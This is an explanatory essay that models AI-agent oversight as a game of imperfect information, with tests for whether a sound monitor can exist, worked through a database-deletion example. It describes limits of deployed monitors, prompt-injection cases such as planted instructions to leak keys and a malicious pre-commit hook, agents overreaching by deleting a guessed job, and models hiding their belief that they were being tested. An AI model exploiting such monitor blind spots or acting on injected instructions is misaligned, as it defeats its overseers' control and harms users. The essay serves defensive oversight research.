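# Overseeing AI agents that act on information their monitors cannot observe

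## What the agent knows and what the monitor sees

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, send messages and edit files. A monitor is a program, another model or a person that checks the agent's actions and decides whether they go ahead. The agent usually knows more than its monitor, because it has read files, web pages and messages that the monitor hasn't seen, and because some of the reasoning behind its choices exists only as numbers inside the model. The monitor therefore has to judge actions without some of the facts that make them right or wrong.

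Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's cloud account. It opens a message from an engineer in a channel the monitor cannot read, then asks to delete a database called orders-old. The engineer may have written that the migration had finished and the old copy could go, or that the migration had failed and nobody should touch the old copy. The monitor should approve the deletion only if the message authorised it, but it receives exactly the same request in both cases. Even a more capable monitor could only make a better guess about which message the engineer sent.

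Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in place of the user. In one incident, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier sees the user's words and the delete command but not the search results, so it cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job's ID or made it up. It blocks such deletions because the job might belong to somebody else.

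### Three kinds of hidden information

The engineer's message is one of the agent's inputs, which include all the files, tool results, and messages from people and other agents that it has read. A monitor may not see an input because nobody connected it to the channel the input came through, or because its designers withheld it. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file (a prompt injection), and text that hijacks the agent might mislead the classifier too. Not seeing an input often does little harm. If a planted instruction leads the agent to post the project's secret keys to an outside address, the classifier can block the action without having seen the instruction, because the user never asked the agent to share the keys. The database case is harder because the text the monitor hasn't seen is what could make the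 action legitimate.

A monitor may also be unable to see the agent's internal state. A language model computes with activations, which are long lists of numbers, and only part of what they encode appears in its text. Before acting, many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought that a monitor can read, but they can also reason without writing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activations into sentences and a second to turn the sentences back into activations. When they used the sentences to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but never wrote that it did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect that models will become harder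 to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

How much an agent's internal state matters depends on the rule the monitor enforces. Two agents could read the same permission and issue the same delete command, one to finish its task and the other to destroy the record of an earlier mistake. The two deletions are the same under a rule about which databases an agent may delete, but only the second violates a rule against concealment.

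The agent may know no more than the monitor about some facts about the world, such as whether a storage folder is public, whether a branch of the code belongs to a colleague, or whether a database has a backup. Anthropic counts honest mistakes about such facts among the causes of dangerous actions, for instance when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy. The monitor can sometimes look the facts up without the agent's help. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now checks whether an upload of code will go somewhere public or private, and it sees the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

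Economists who study contracts draw a similar division. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers monitoring that may reveal the state that determines everyone's payoffs, the agent's private characteristics, or an action the agent took in private. The third mostly doesn't apply when every action has to pass through the monitor, as the delete command does. The framework also includes a constraint that applies to any monitor, whose policy can depend on the signal it receives but never directly on the hidden facts behind that signal.

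### Seeing something and failing to understand it

A monitor can misjudge an action even when it can see the decisive fact. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it had all the relevant information but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

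People also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt's command with a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, possibly because of fatigue. They had no code of their own at stake, so the comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage. Still, the result shows that displaying the whole command can do little to help a human reviewer.

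The difficulty grows with several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer may have a readable log of every agent's actions and still fail to work out what happened overall, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread over many agents and handoffs. In the extreme case, a monitor could record every activation and learn nothing from them.

Better training, more time or a stronger model can help a monitor that misunderstands what it sees, but they cannot supply the contents of a message it never received. The theory of games with hidden information addresses this problem of missing information, and it assumes that the monitor draws every valid conclusion from what it sees. If this ideal monitor cannot do the job, no real monitor with the same view can, though a real one may still fail where the ideal one succeeds.

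### What monitors of deployed agents read today

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they left the prose and the tool results in, the classifier did worse on the test set of overreaching actions. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence over the decision. An ideal monitor would not do worse with more material, since it could ignore whatever it didn't need. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

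Facts about the environment were more useful. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic misbehaviour, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about the repository and the rules for handling data. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI gives the monitor of its internal coding agents much more information. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that this monitor reads the full conversation, including chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, and that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers: probes that read activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and a human response. A monitor built this way sees most of the agent's inputs and a little of its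 internal state. It cannot see unwritten reasoning that the probes miss or facts about the world that nobody has looked up.

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Researchers have begun to measure this for current models. The game-theoretic question of what a monitor could possibly guarantee, given what it can see, comes logically before such measurement.

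### Perfect and imperfect information

Chess is a game of perfect information, because both players see the whole board and remember every move. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because a player sees all of the bets but only some of the cards, and has to choose one bet for every hand the opponents might be holding. A poker player cannot follow the rule "call if the opponent is bluffing", because the player cannot tell a bluff from a strong hand. Likewise, the monitor cannot follow the rule "approve if the engineer gave permission". Its rule has to give the same answer in any two situations that look alike to it.

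An agent may know the full situation while its monitor does not. Chatterjee and Doyen, in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, call a game one-sided when one player has a partial view and the other sees everything. They distinguish these from games where both players see everything and games where both have a partial view. Poker is an example of the last kind, because each player's cards are hidden from the others.

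Designers can treat an agent as an opponent even if it is not hostile. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, and it tunes its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The adversarial assumption provides a guarantee, because a monitor that can withstand an agent that knows all the facts and chooses the worst possible actions can also withstand a careless agent that takes the same actions by accident. The assumption is pessimistic, since the agent may not know all the facts.

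### Sound, transparent and useful

Ideally, a monitor is both sound, meaning it never lets a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent, meaning it never blocks or alters acceptable behaviour. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies both terms to gates that check an agent's tool calls, building on work by Schneider and by Ligatti and colleagues on monitors for ordinary programs. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day. A gate can enforce this rule exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. Another rule forbids emailing personal data to recipients who are not on an approved list. To enforce that one, the gate must judge what counts as personal data, and it can be wrong.

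Soundness on its own is cheap. Both of these rules are safety objectives: they require that something bad never happens, so every breach shows at some definite point in the history. A blocked action has no outside effect and so cannot add a breach. A monitor that blocks everything is therefore sound, and nobody would want it. Approving everything is perfectly transparent and equally worthless. (Anyone who has watched a data migration stop halfway may doubt that refusals are harmless, and Ray's basic model does leave out delays, retries and the agent's reaction to being refused. Ray treats those in a separate model.)

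It is hard for a monitor to be both sound and transparent, and for orders-old it is impossible. If the monitor approves the request, it is unsound, because the engineer might have forbidden the deletion. If it refuses, it is not transparent, because the engineer might have allowed it. Choosing at random exposes it to both errors.

A monitor may still be useful without being fully transparent. It could make the agent archive the database before deleting it, or ask the engineer, and the agent would finish its work a little later. The useful question is therefore whether a monitor can be sound and still let the agent do its job. If none can, the people in charge have to accept some errors, gather more information, or find a way to make the agent report truthfully what it knows. Anthropic's classifier is an example of accepting errors. It missed 17% of overreaching actions, and it also blocked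 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000.

### How hard the question is to answer

Given a description of the possible situations, the moves and what the monitor sees, a computer can often work out whether a suitable monitor exists. The time this takes depends on the size of the description, n, and computer scientists classify problems by how fast that time grows as n increases.

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
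- NP and coNP: in NP every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP every "no" answer has one.
- PSPACE: the memory needed grows polynomially, though the running time may be far longer.
- EXPTIME: the number of steps may grow like 2 to the power of a polynomial in n.
- 2EXPTIME: the exponent itself may grow exponentially.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

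A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Hidden information can make a problem much harder to solve. In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) study games in which a player tries to reach a target and the description lists every state. Deciding whether the player can win is P-complete with perfect information and EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information. The usual method must track sets of states that the player cannot rule out, and 20 states have more than a million subsets.

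### Where the theory comes from

The theory is decades older than AI agents. In *Universal games of incomplete information* (1979) and *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984), Reif studied games in which parts of each position are private to one player, and proved that predicting the winner of the hardest such games is complete for doubly exponential time. (Most later authors call Reif's "incomplete" information imperfect, and game theorists now tend to keep "incomplete" for uncertainty about the other players' aims.) In the 1980s, control engineers worked on a problem closely related to the monitor's, which was how to steer a machine when its sensors showed only part of its state. Chatterjee and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a paper first presented in 2006, which gave algorithms for a controller that does not see the private state of the machine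 it controls. Applications to AI agents are recent. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to oversee. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds hidden information on both sides. The AI starts with a private fact that the human never observes directly, and the human has private knowledge of which outcomes are worth having.

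## Writing the oversight problem as a game

Before anyone can work out whether some monitor could handle the request to delete orders-old, they have to describe the situation precisely enough for a computer to search it. Chatterjee and colleagues provide a suitable form. Their game structure is a tuple G = ⟨L, l₀, Σ, Δ, O, γ⟩ with these parts:

- L is a finite set of states, and l₀ is the state in which the game starts.
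- Σ is a finite set of moves for Player 1.
- Δ is a set of transitions (ℓ, σ, ℓ′), each meaning that move σ in state ℓ can lead to state ℓ′.
- O is a finite set of observations, and γ maps each observation to the states that produce it.

The monitor is Player 1. Player 2 stands for everything the monitor doesn't control, which includes the agent, the engineer who wrote the message, any attacker and the network. In each turn the monitor picks a move, and Player 2 picks the next state from those that Δ allows. The monitor then sees the new state's observation. A play continues forever, and a session that has ended stays in its last state.

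The structure has to meet two conditions. Each state must produce exactly one observation, so that the observations partition the states, and every move must be available in every state. The second condition keeps the available moves from revealing hidden information. If "allow" were available only when the engineer had approved, the monitor could learn about the approval by looking at its own list of options.

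In most board games, a player chooses one of the transitions leading out of the current state. Doyen and Raskin explain in *Games with Imperfect Information* that a player who doesn't know the current state cannot choose this way. The monitor therefore picks a named move, and the hidden state determines where the move leads. "Allow" leads to an acceptable deletion if the engineer approved it and to a disaster if not.

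A strategy for the monitor is a function α that assigns a move to every history. It is observation-based if α(ρ) = α(ρ′) whenever the monitor makes the same observations and moves in the same order in histories ρ and ρ′. A real monitor can only run observation-based strategies, but they may use memory. For example, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a capability monitor that keeps a list of the tools the agent may use. A trusted input can add tools to the list, and reading untrusted content removes a fixed set of them. The list depends only on events the monitor has seen, so the strategy is observation-based.

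Both players know the whole structure of the game, and the only thing the monitor doesn't know is the current state. This assumption is hard to meet in practice, because the designer has to list every hidden possibility that matters. For example, the engineer may have approved deleting a different database with the same name. If the model has no state for that possibility, its guarantees don't cover it.

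### Fitting the agent's request into the state

In real oversight, the agent makes a request and the monitor answers it, but in the game the monitor moves first in each turn. The game can still represent real oversight if Player 2's choice of the next state includes the agent's next request. A state then consists of a situation and a pending request, and the observation contains the request and whatever else the monitor can see.

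Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use the same device in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* to show a player its own last move. They store the move in the state and reveal it in the observation, which enlarges the game only polynomially. The device also works when a player sees only part of an action, as when a monitor sees that the agent asks to run cleanup.sh but not what the script contains. Two requests with different scripts then produce the same observation.

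What counts as one request depends on where the monitor is placed. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places it at the boundary of the virtual machine the agent runs in, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all arrive as the same kinds of file and network operations. A monitor that checks tool calls would receive a single request to run cleanup.sh, whereas the monitor in *Kairos* would receive a request for each change the script tried to make outside the machine.

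### Choosing what is hidden

A state should record only the facts that affect whether an action is acceptable or what can happen next, because n independent yes-or-no facts produce 2ⁿ states. For instance, it should include the agent's reasons only if the rule is about them.

*Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (Bulychev, Cassez et al., 2012) offers a convenient way to describe the monitor's view. It defines an observation as the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions about the state, so two states look alike if they give the same answers. For the Claude Code classifier, none of the questions would be about tool results. Anthropic runs a separate probe that screens tool results for planted instructions. A designer who treats the probe and the classifier as one monitor has to add the probe's verdict to the observation, which gives the combined monitor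 a little information about text that the classifier never reads.

Some sources of information don't divide the states into separate groups, because the same state can produce different observations. Doyen and Raskin give the example of a thermometer with a known margin of error, which can show several readings at the same temperature. Similarly, if the engineer approved the deletion by phone, a search of the approval records may or may not find an entry. Chatterjee and colleagues handle this by making each state a pair of the underlying fact and the observation it produced. Player 2 chooses both, so the worst-case analysis includes the least helpful observation.

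### Choosing what the monitor may do

The simplest monitor can only allow or block. The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* works this way, and the agent receives the monitor's decision in the same step. An agent that learns it was blocked can reword its request or try another approach. The game already covers these reactions because Player 2's choices can depend on everything that has happened.

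With only these two moves, the monitor must decide as soon as a request arrives. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that is setting up a code repository and reads a guide telling it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, but an attacker can use one too. Kairos can defer the decision by applying the change to a staged copy and letting the agent continue. In the example, the agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy refuses that request, and a reviewing model, which can now see what the hook does, discards the hook.

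Kairos can hold back changes to files, and it can hold back outgoing messages if the agent doesn't need the real reply. When the agent does need the reply, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before the request leaves.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of the harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% with no defence. A strict version, which refused everything it couldn't approve under the written policy, stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The strict version lacks both the deferral and the reviewing model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from deferral.

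A monitor could also replace the agent's proposed action with another. Ray proves that if a gate must be both sound and transparent, substitution doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, but holding an action back does. In Ray's example, a monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that must decide at once can't enforce this rule, because it can't recall a payment, and blocking one would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Ray's result about substitution depends on requiring full transparency, and a designer who accepts a short delay may still gain from substitution.

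Two more moves are useful for orders-old. The monitor can query the approval record, which changes what it knows without changing the database. It can also require a backup as a precaution, so that a mistake does less damage. In the game, both moves are additional elements of Σ.

Deployed systems combine several of these moves. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A game model of this rule needs two counters in the state. The monitor always knows their values because it remembers its own moves.

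### Choosing what counts as a violation

The objective is the set of plays that count as success. It must require some usefulness, or a computer searching for a winning monitor may return one that blocks everything.

The phrasing of that demand determines whether it is a safety objective. A requirement that an authorised deletion go through eventually is not one, because the monitor could always approve the deletion later, so no finite history shows a breach. Requiring the deletion to go through by the monitor's second move turns the demand into a safety objective, because the monitor has definitely failed if the deadline passes without it. The designer must then add a counter to the state and choose a number of moves, which is bound to be somewhat arbitrary.

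The designer also has to decide whether harm counts if somebody can undo it. For orders-old, the rule here is that an unauthorised deletion is tolerable if a backup exists. An owner who cared about who may delete data, as well as about losing it, would reject that rule, and then ordering backups would no longer help the monitor.

### Choosing how strong the opponent is

The worst-case game, in which Player 2 sees the full state, is conservative because a monitor that wins it also wins against any weaker opponent. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) also gives a test for showing that a monitor cannot win. If the monitor could not win with a full view of the state against an opponent with a partial view, it cannot win the real game either.

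A monitor's strategy is sure winning if no possible play violates the objective. Chatterjee and Doyen prove in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* that assuming the agent sees everything does not change whether the monitor has such a strategy. If a strategy permits a violation, some fixed sequence of choices by the agent (Player 2) produces it, and the agent can follow that sequence by counting turns, without observing anything else. For example, an agent that does not know whether the engineer approved the deletion can still request it when the engineer did not.

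Worst-case analysis can be too strict when some events are random. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger note in their survey that, for sure winning, random events count as the adversary's choices. Suppose a backup silently fails once in a million attempts. In the worst-case game, it fails when the monitor needs it, so no monitor that relies on backups can be certain of avoiding a loss. The designer can leave the failure out of the model and state the omission, or accept a guarantee that holds with high probability.

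Sure winning also does not account for unpredictability. Doyen and Raskin point out that once Player 1 has fixed a deterministic strategy, Player 2 can in effect anticipate the next move, which they call unrealistic in practice. A monitor that inspects requests at random might deter or catch an agent that cannot guess which ones it will inspect, but this does not count toward sure winning.

A more realistic model would limit what the agent knows. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2014) studies opponents with a partial view, and its results suggest that this limit can make the problem harder to solve. Suppose a monitor doesn't randomise and must reach some target with probability 1. Deciding whether it can do so is EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees everything, and 2EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees more than the monitor but not everything. If the monitor may randomise,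 the problem is EXPTIME-complete in both cases. When the monitor can see things that the opponent can't, its strategy may need an amount of memory that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds. Assuming that the agent sees everything is therefore often easier to compute with, as well as safer.

Other models remove the conflict. For instance, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives the AI and the human a shared reward, which makes the agent's incentives the main subject.

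### The deletion request as a game

With these choices, the orders-old problem needs six main states. The letter A means the engineer authorised the deletion and U means the engineer did not, but the monitor cannot see which. The digit 1 means a backup exists and 0 means none does, and the monitor can see this.

| State | What is true | What the monitor sees | After "allow" | After "back up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
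| A0 | Authorised, no backup | Deletion requested, no backup | D | A1 |
| U0 | Not authorised, no backup | Deletion requested, no backup | X | U1 |
| A1 | Authorised, backup exists | Deletion requested, backup exists | D | A1 |
| U1 | Not authorised, backup exists | Deletion requested, backup exists | D | U1 |
| D | Deleted acceptably or recoverably | Database gone | D | D |
| X | Deleted with neither authorisation nor backup | Database gone | X | X |

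Blocking leaves the state unchanged, and the agent repeats its request. A query doesn't change the underlying facts either, but it shows the monitor whether the engineer approved. To represent the answer in the game, the designer adds paired states such as "A0, approval found", which behaves like A0 but has its own observation. The example assumes that the approval record is accurate.

Play begins in an extra start state, from which Player 2 moves to A0 or U0 whatever the monitor does. This opening turn doesn't count towards the deadline. In this small version, Player 2 has no choices after that, because the agent keeps making the same request. A fuller model would let the agent withdraw the request or propose something else, but the monitor's difficulty comes entirely from the hidden choice at the start.

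The objective is that the play never reaches X and that, if the engineer authorised the deletion, the monitor allows it by its second move. The state must therefore also include a count of the monitor's moves. If the play is still in A0 or A1 after two of them, the monitor has failed. The deadline leaves time for one preparatory step, and either a query or a backup is enough.

### Objectives that depend on what the monitor never sees

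This model still contains an easy mistake. Chatterjee and colleagues define objectives over the sequence of observations and moves, so two plays that look alike to Player 1 must both succeed or both fail. The deletion game does not meet this condition, because D and X produce the same observation, "database gone", but one is acceptable and the other is a violation.

Labelling the observations themselves as safe or unsafe would not work. If "database gone" counts as safe, a monitor that approves every deletion passes the test. If it counts as unsafe, any monitor that ever permits a deletion fails. The deadline causes the same problem. A monitor that has blocked twice sees the same thing whether it wrongly obstructed an authorised deletion or rightly stopped an unauthorised one.

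Bulychev and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the controller can observe whether the state is safe, because a player should be able to know whether it has lost. That assumption may be reasonable for a controller with well-placed sensors, but it doesn't fit an AI monitor, which may approve a disastrous deletion and never learn of the damage.

Safety objectives have a simple repair. Chatterjee and Doyen turn each bad state into a sink, a state the play can never leave, and then make the sinks visible. In the deletion game, X gets its own observation, and so does the state in which the deadline for an authorised deletion has passed. The real monitor won't receive these observations, but they couldn't help it win. Once a violation has occurred, the game is lost, so the monitor's moves matter only if there has been no violation, and it can always act as if there has been none. A winning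 strategy for the repaired game therefore also works for the real monitor.

The repair must reveal only the event that ends the game. For example, a company might tolerate up to three bad deletions a month. If the model revealed the first one, the monitor could become stricter, which a real monitor unaware of the mistake couldn't do. The designer should instead keep the count hidden and have the fourth bad deletion lead to a visible sink state.

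Objectives about what happens over an unlimited time are harder. Suppose an agent maintains a service indefinitely, and a replica hidden from the monitor must be in sync infinitely often (a Büchi objective). Making the synced state visible would now help the monitor, since the game continues after each visit to that state. Tracking which states are possible is not enough to determine whether the objective is met. Suppose there are two possible histories, and at every step the replica is in sync in one and out of sync in the other. If the replica alternates in both histories, both satisfy the objective. If it is always in sync in the first and never in the second, the second fails. The monitor would track the same set of possible states at every step in both cases.

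To tell such cases apart, the analysis must track how the possible histories continue as well as where they currently are. Doyen and Raskin point to techniques related to a 1988 construction by Safra. Chatterjee and Doyen describe a version that adds a second machine to the game. This machine reads the monitor's observations and moves, and it accepts a sequence only if no losing play could have produced it. The monitor can see the machine's state, so the new objective is observable. The machine can be exponentially larger than the original game, but because it is deterministic, solving the combined game still takes exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

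## Checking whether a sound and useful monitor can exist

A monitor that can only allow or block requests cannot be both sound and transparent for orders-old, for a reason that applies to any system. Suppose two histories, h and h′, look alike to the monitor and end in the same request, which is acceptable after h but a violation after h′. Suppose also that the monitor has made no mistakes so far in either history. Its strategy is observation-based, so it must give the same answer in both. Allowing the request lets a violation through after h′, and blocking it stops acceptable behaviour after h.

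Choosing at random doesn't help. A monitor that allows the request with probability p misses the violation after h′ with probability p and wrongly blocks the acceptable request after h with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is, so they can't both be zero.

Ray built 123 pairs of cases from the tasks in AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair contain exactly the same tool call, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell which is unauthorised, however capable it is.

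Two histories conflict if they look the same to the monitor but the same request is acceptable after one and a violation after the other. If every violation arrives as a request that the monitor can block, conflicts are the only obstacle to a sound and transparent monitor. When there are none, the monitor can allow a request if it is acceptable after at least one history that fits what the monitor has seen. This rule is transparent because the true history always fits. It is also sound, because if it allowed a violation, the true history and the one that justified allowing the request would conflict.

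### Searching for a conflict

A system that can run forever has infinitely many histories, so a computer can't compare them one by one. It can compare states instead, because a well-built state records everything that decides whether a request is acceptable. The procedure runs two copies of the system side by side and keeps them matched on what the monitor sees:

1. Start with both copies in the initial state.
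2. For each pair of states reached, check the pending request in both. If it is acceptable in one and a violation in the other, stop, because the system has a conflict.
3. Otherwise, allow the request in both copies if it is acceptable, or block it in both if it is a violation. Then add every pair of next states that produce the same observation.
4. If no new pairs appear, there is no conflict, and a sound and transparent monitor exists.

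Soundness and transparency together determine the monitor's move in every pair that isn't in conflict, so the search only has to find which pairs are reachable. A system with n states and m transitions has at most n² pairs of states, and the search examines at most m² pairs of transitions, so it runs in polynomial time. With 20 states, there are at most 400 pairs to check, compared with more than a million sets of states.

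Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, calls this structure a twin plant. Control engineers use "plant" to mean the system under control. Yin's version also covers steps the monitor cannot observe, each of which moves one copy and leaves the other where it is.

For orders-old, the search finds a conflict almost at once and stops. Both copies begin in the start state, and Player 2 moves each of them to A0 or U0. These two states produce the same observation, "deletion requested, no backup", so (A0, U0) is one of the pairs to check. The pair is a conflict because allowing the deletion leads to D from A0 and to X from U0.

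Either of two small changes to the system would remove the conflict. If a backup had existed from the start, the copies would reach A1 and U1 instead. Those states also look alike to the monitor, but the deletion is tolerable in both, so the monitor doesn't need to tell them apart. If the monitor could read the engineer's message, A0 and U0 would produce different observations and the search would never pair them.

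A failed test gives the designer a useful example. If the computer records how it reached each pair, it can print the two histories that led to the conflict, and comparing them shows which fact the monitor lacks. However, the test is only as accurate as its list of states, which can be enormous. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

### When the monitor has other moves

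A sound and useful monitor can still exist despite a conflict if the monitor has other moves. In orders-old, a backup or a query is enough, but the two-copy test doesn't cover either move and reports a conflict at (A0, U0).

The analysis has to track the whole set of states that the monitor cannot rule out, called its belief support, and find a move that works for every state in the set. Checking only that some move works for each pair of states the monitor can't tell apart can give the wrong answer. Suppose a script is about to wipe one of three databases, and the monitor doesn't know which one and has time to back up only two. If only two databases could be the target, backing up both is safe, but no move is safe when all three are possible. Tracking the whole set means solving the full game, which Chatterjee and colleagues show to be EXPTIME-complete when the monitor has to reach a target.

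Relaxing transparency makes the problem harder, even for a monitor that only allows or blocks actions. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) considers a supervisor that must permit some behaviour, must prevent some other behaviour, and may either permit or prevent the rest. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor exists.

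The proof depends on the fact that when the supervisor blocks an optional event, what happens instead may reveal which hidden state the system is in. An algorithm has to work out which blocks are acceptable for this purpose. Similarly, if an agent reacts to a refusal differently depending on what it has read, its reaction could reveal what it read.

Another variant in the same paper requires only that the system never get stuck, not that the monitor permit particular behaviour. Tsitsiklis proves that checking whether a monitor can do this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even when no behaviour is forbidden. Full transparency is a demanding standard, but it makes the test easy because it leaves the monitor little to decide.

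### Observability and controllability

Control engineers arrived at the same test while studying machines and communication protocols. In their theory, a supervisor watches a sequence of events and can prevent some of them. Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) distinguishes the events a supervisor can control from those it can observe, since it may be able to prevent an event it cannot observe, or observe one it cannot prevent.

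A supervisor can produce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if that behaviour meets two conditions. Tsitsiklis credits this result to a 1986 report by Cieslak and colleagues.

- Controllability: no event that the supervisor cannot prevent ever turns an acceptable history into a violation.
- Observability: if two acceptable histories look alike and a preventable event is acceptable after one of them, it is also acceptable after the other, provided it can happen there.

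The second condition says that there are no conflicts. The first is needed because the allow-or-block argument assumed that the monitor could block every violation. Suppose the agent starts cleanup.sh, which then deletes files without making another request. A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot stop those deletions, even if it can see them. The designer has to either treat starting the script as the violation or put the monitor somewhere it can intercept each deletion, as Kairos does at the boundary of the virtual machine.

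Tsitsiklis proved that a computer can check both conditions in polynomial time. The test for observability builds two histories at once, which must have the same sequence of visible events but can differ in their hidden events. It searches for an event that is acceptable after one history and forbidden after the other. The behaviour is observable exactly when no such pair of histories has such an event.

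Checking that a supervisor exists is easier than writing it out. In Tsitsiklis's example, a hidden event picks a number k between 1 and n and decides which of two final events is allowed. The supervisor then observes n bits. Only bit k indicates which final event is allowed, but k is revealed only after the last bit. The supervisor therefore has to store all n bits, which takes at least 2ⁿ states, while the system itself needs only about n².

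A monitor that runs as software does not need to compute the complete table of the supervisor's states in advance. With n = 40, that table would have about a trillion rows, but each row can be represented by 40 bits, which fit in five bytes. Yin points out that a program can update the set of possible states in polynomial time after each observation. If the two-copy test finds no conflict, the monitor can keep this set in memory and allow a request whenever it is acceptable in the states the set contains.

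*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) extends the test to two supervisors that see different events and don't share what they see. Either supervisor can block an event that it controls. For each violation, at least one supervisor that can block it must be able to tell that it is a violation. The extended test follows the true history alongside one history per supervisor that looks the same to that supervisor, and it still takes polynomial time.

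### Detecting a violation afterwards

Some violations can be repaired if somebody notices them in time. For instance, a company that keeps deleted databases for thirty days needs to learn of a wrongful deletion within that period. Sampath and colleagues introduced the relevant property, diagnosability, in 1995. A system is diagnosable if there is a number D such that the monitor can always be certain of a violation at most D steps after it happens. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that this is equivalent to the existence of an alarm that always sounds within D steps of a violation and never sounds without one.

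Bollig illustrates the definition with small systems in which the error itself is invisible:

| After the error | Can the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| One normal-looking step, then a visible signal forever | Yes, within two steps |
| Normal-looking steps forever | No |
| Normal-looking steps for any length of time, then a visible signal forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by first building the alarm, which takes exponential time. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) gives a method that doesn't. The two-copy version of the test looks for two histories that continue to look alike, one with a violation and one without. To test a particular D, it checks whether the copies can stay matched for D steps after the violation. To test whether any D will do,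 it looks for a loop of matched pairs in which one copy has had a violation and the other hasn't.

Looking for a loop is enough because there are at most n² pairs. Two copies that stay matched for more than n² steps must revisit a pair, and they can then repeat the same circuit forever. If a finite system has no such loop, the monitor will detect every violation within n² steps. This argument fails for the last row of the table only because its model excludes infinite waits but allows finite waits of any length.

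Orders-old also fails this test. After the deletion, D and X both show "database gone" at every later step, so the pair (D, X) loops and the monitor can never determine whether the deletion was wrong. If the owner of a wrongly deleted database always complained within a week, the system would become diagnosable, and a week without a complaint would show that the deletion had been acceptable.

The designer must run this test on the original model, in which X and D look alike. Giving X its own observation was harmless for solving the game, but in this test it would give the monitor the fact it is supposed to discover, so every violation would appear immediately detectable.

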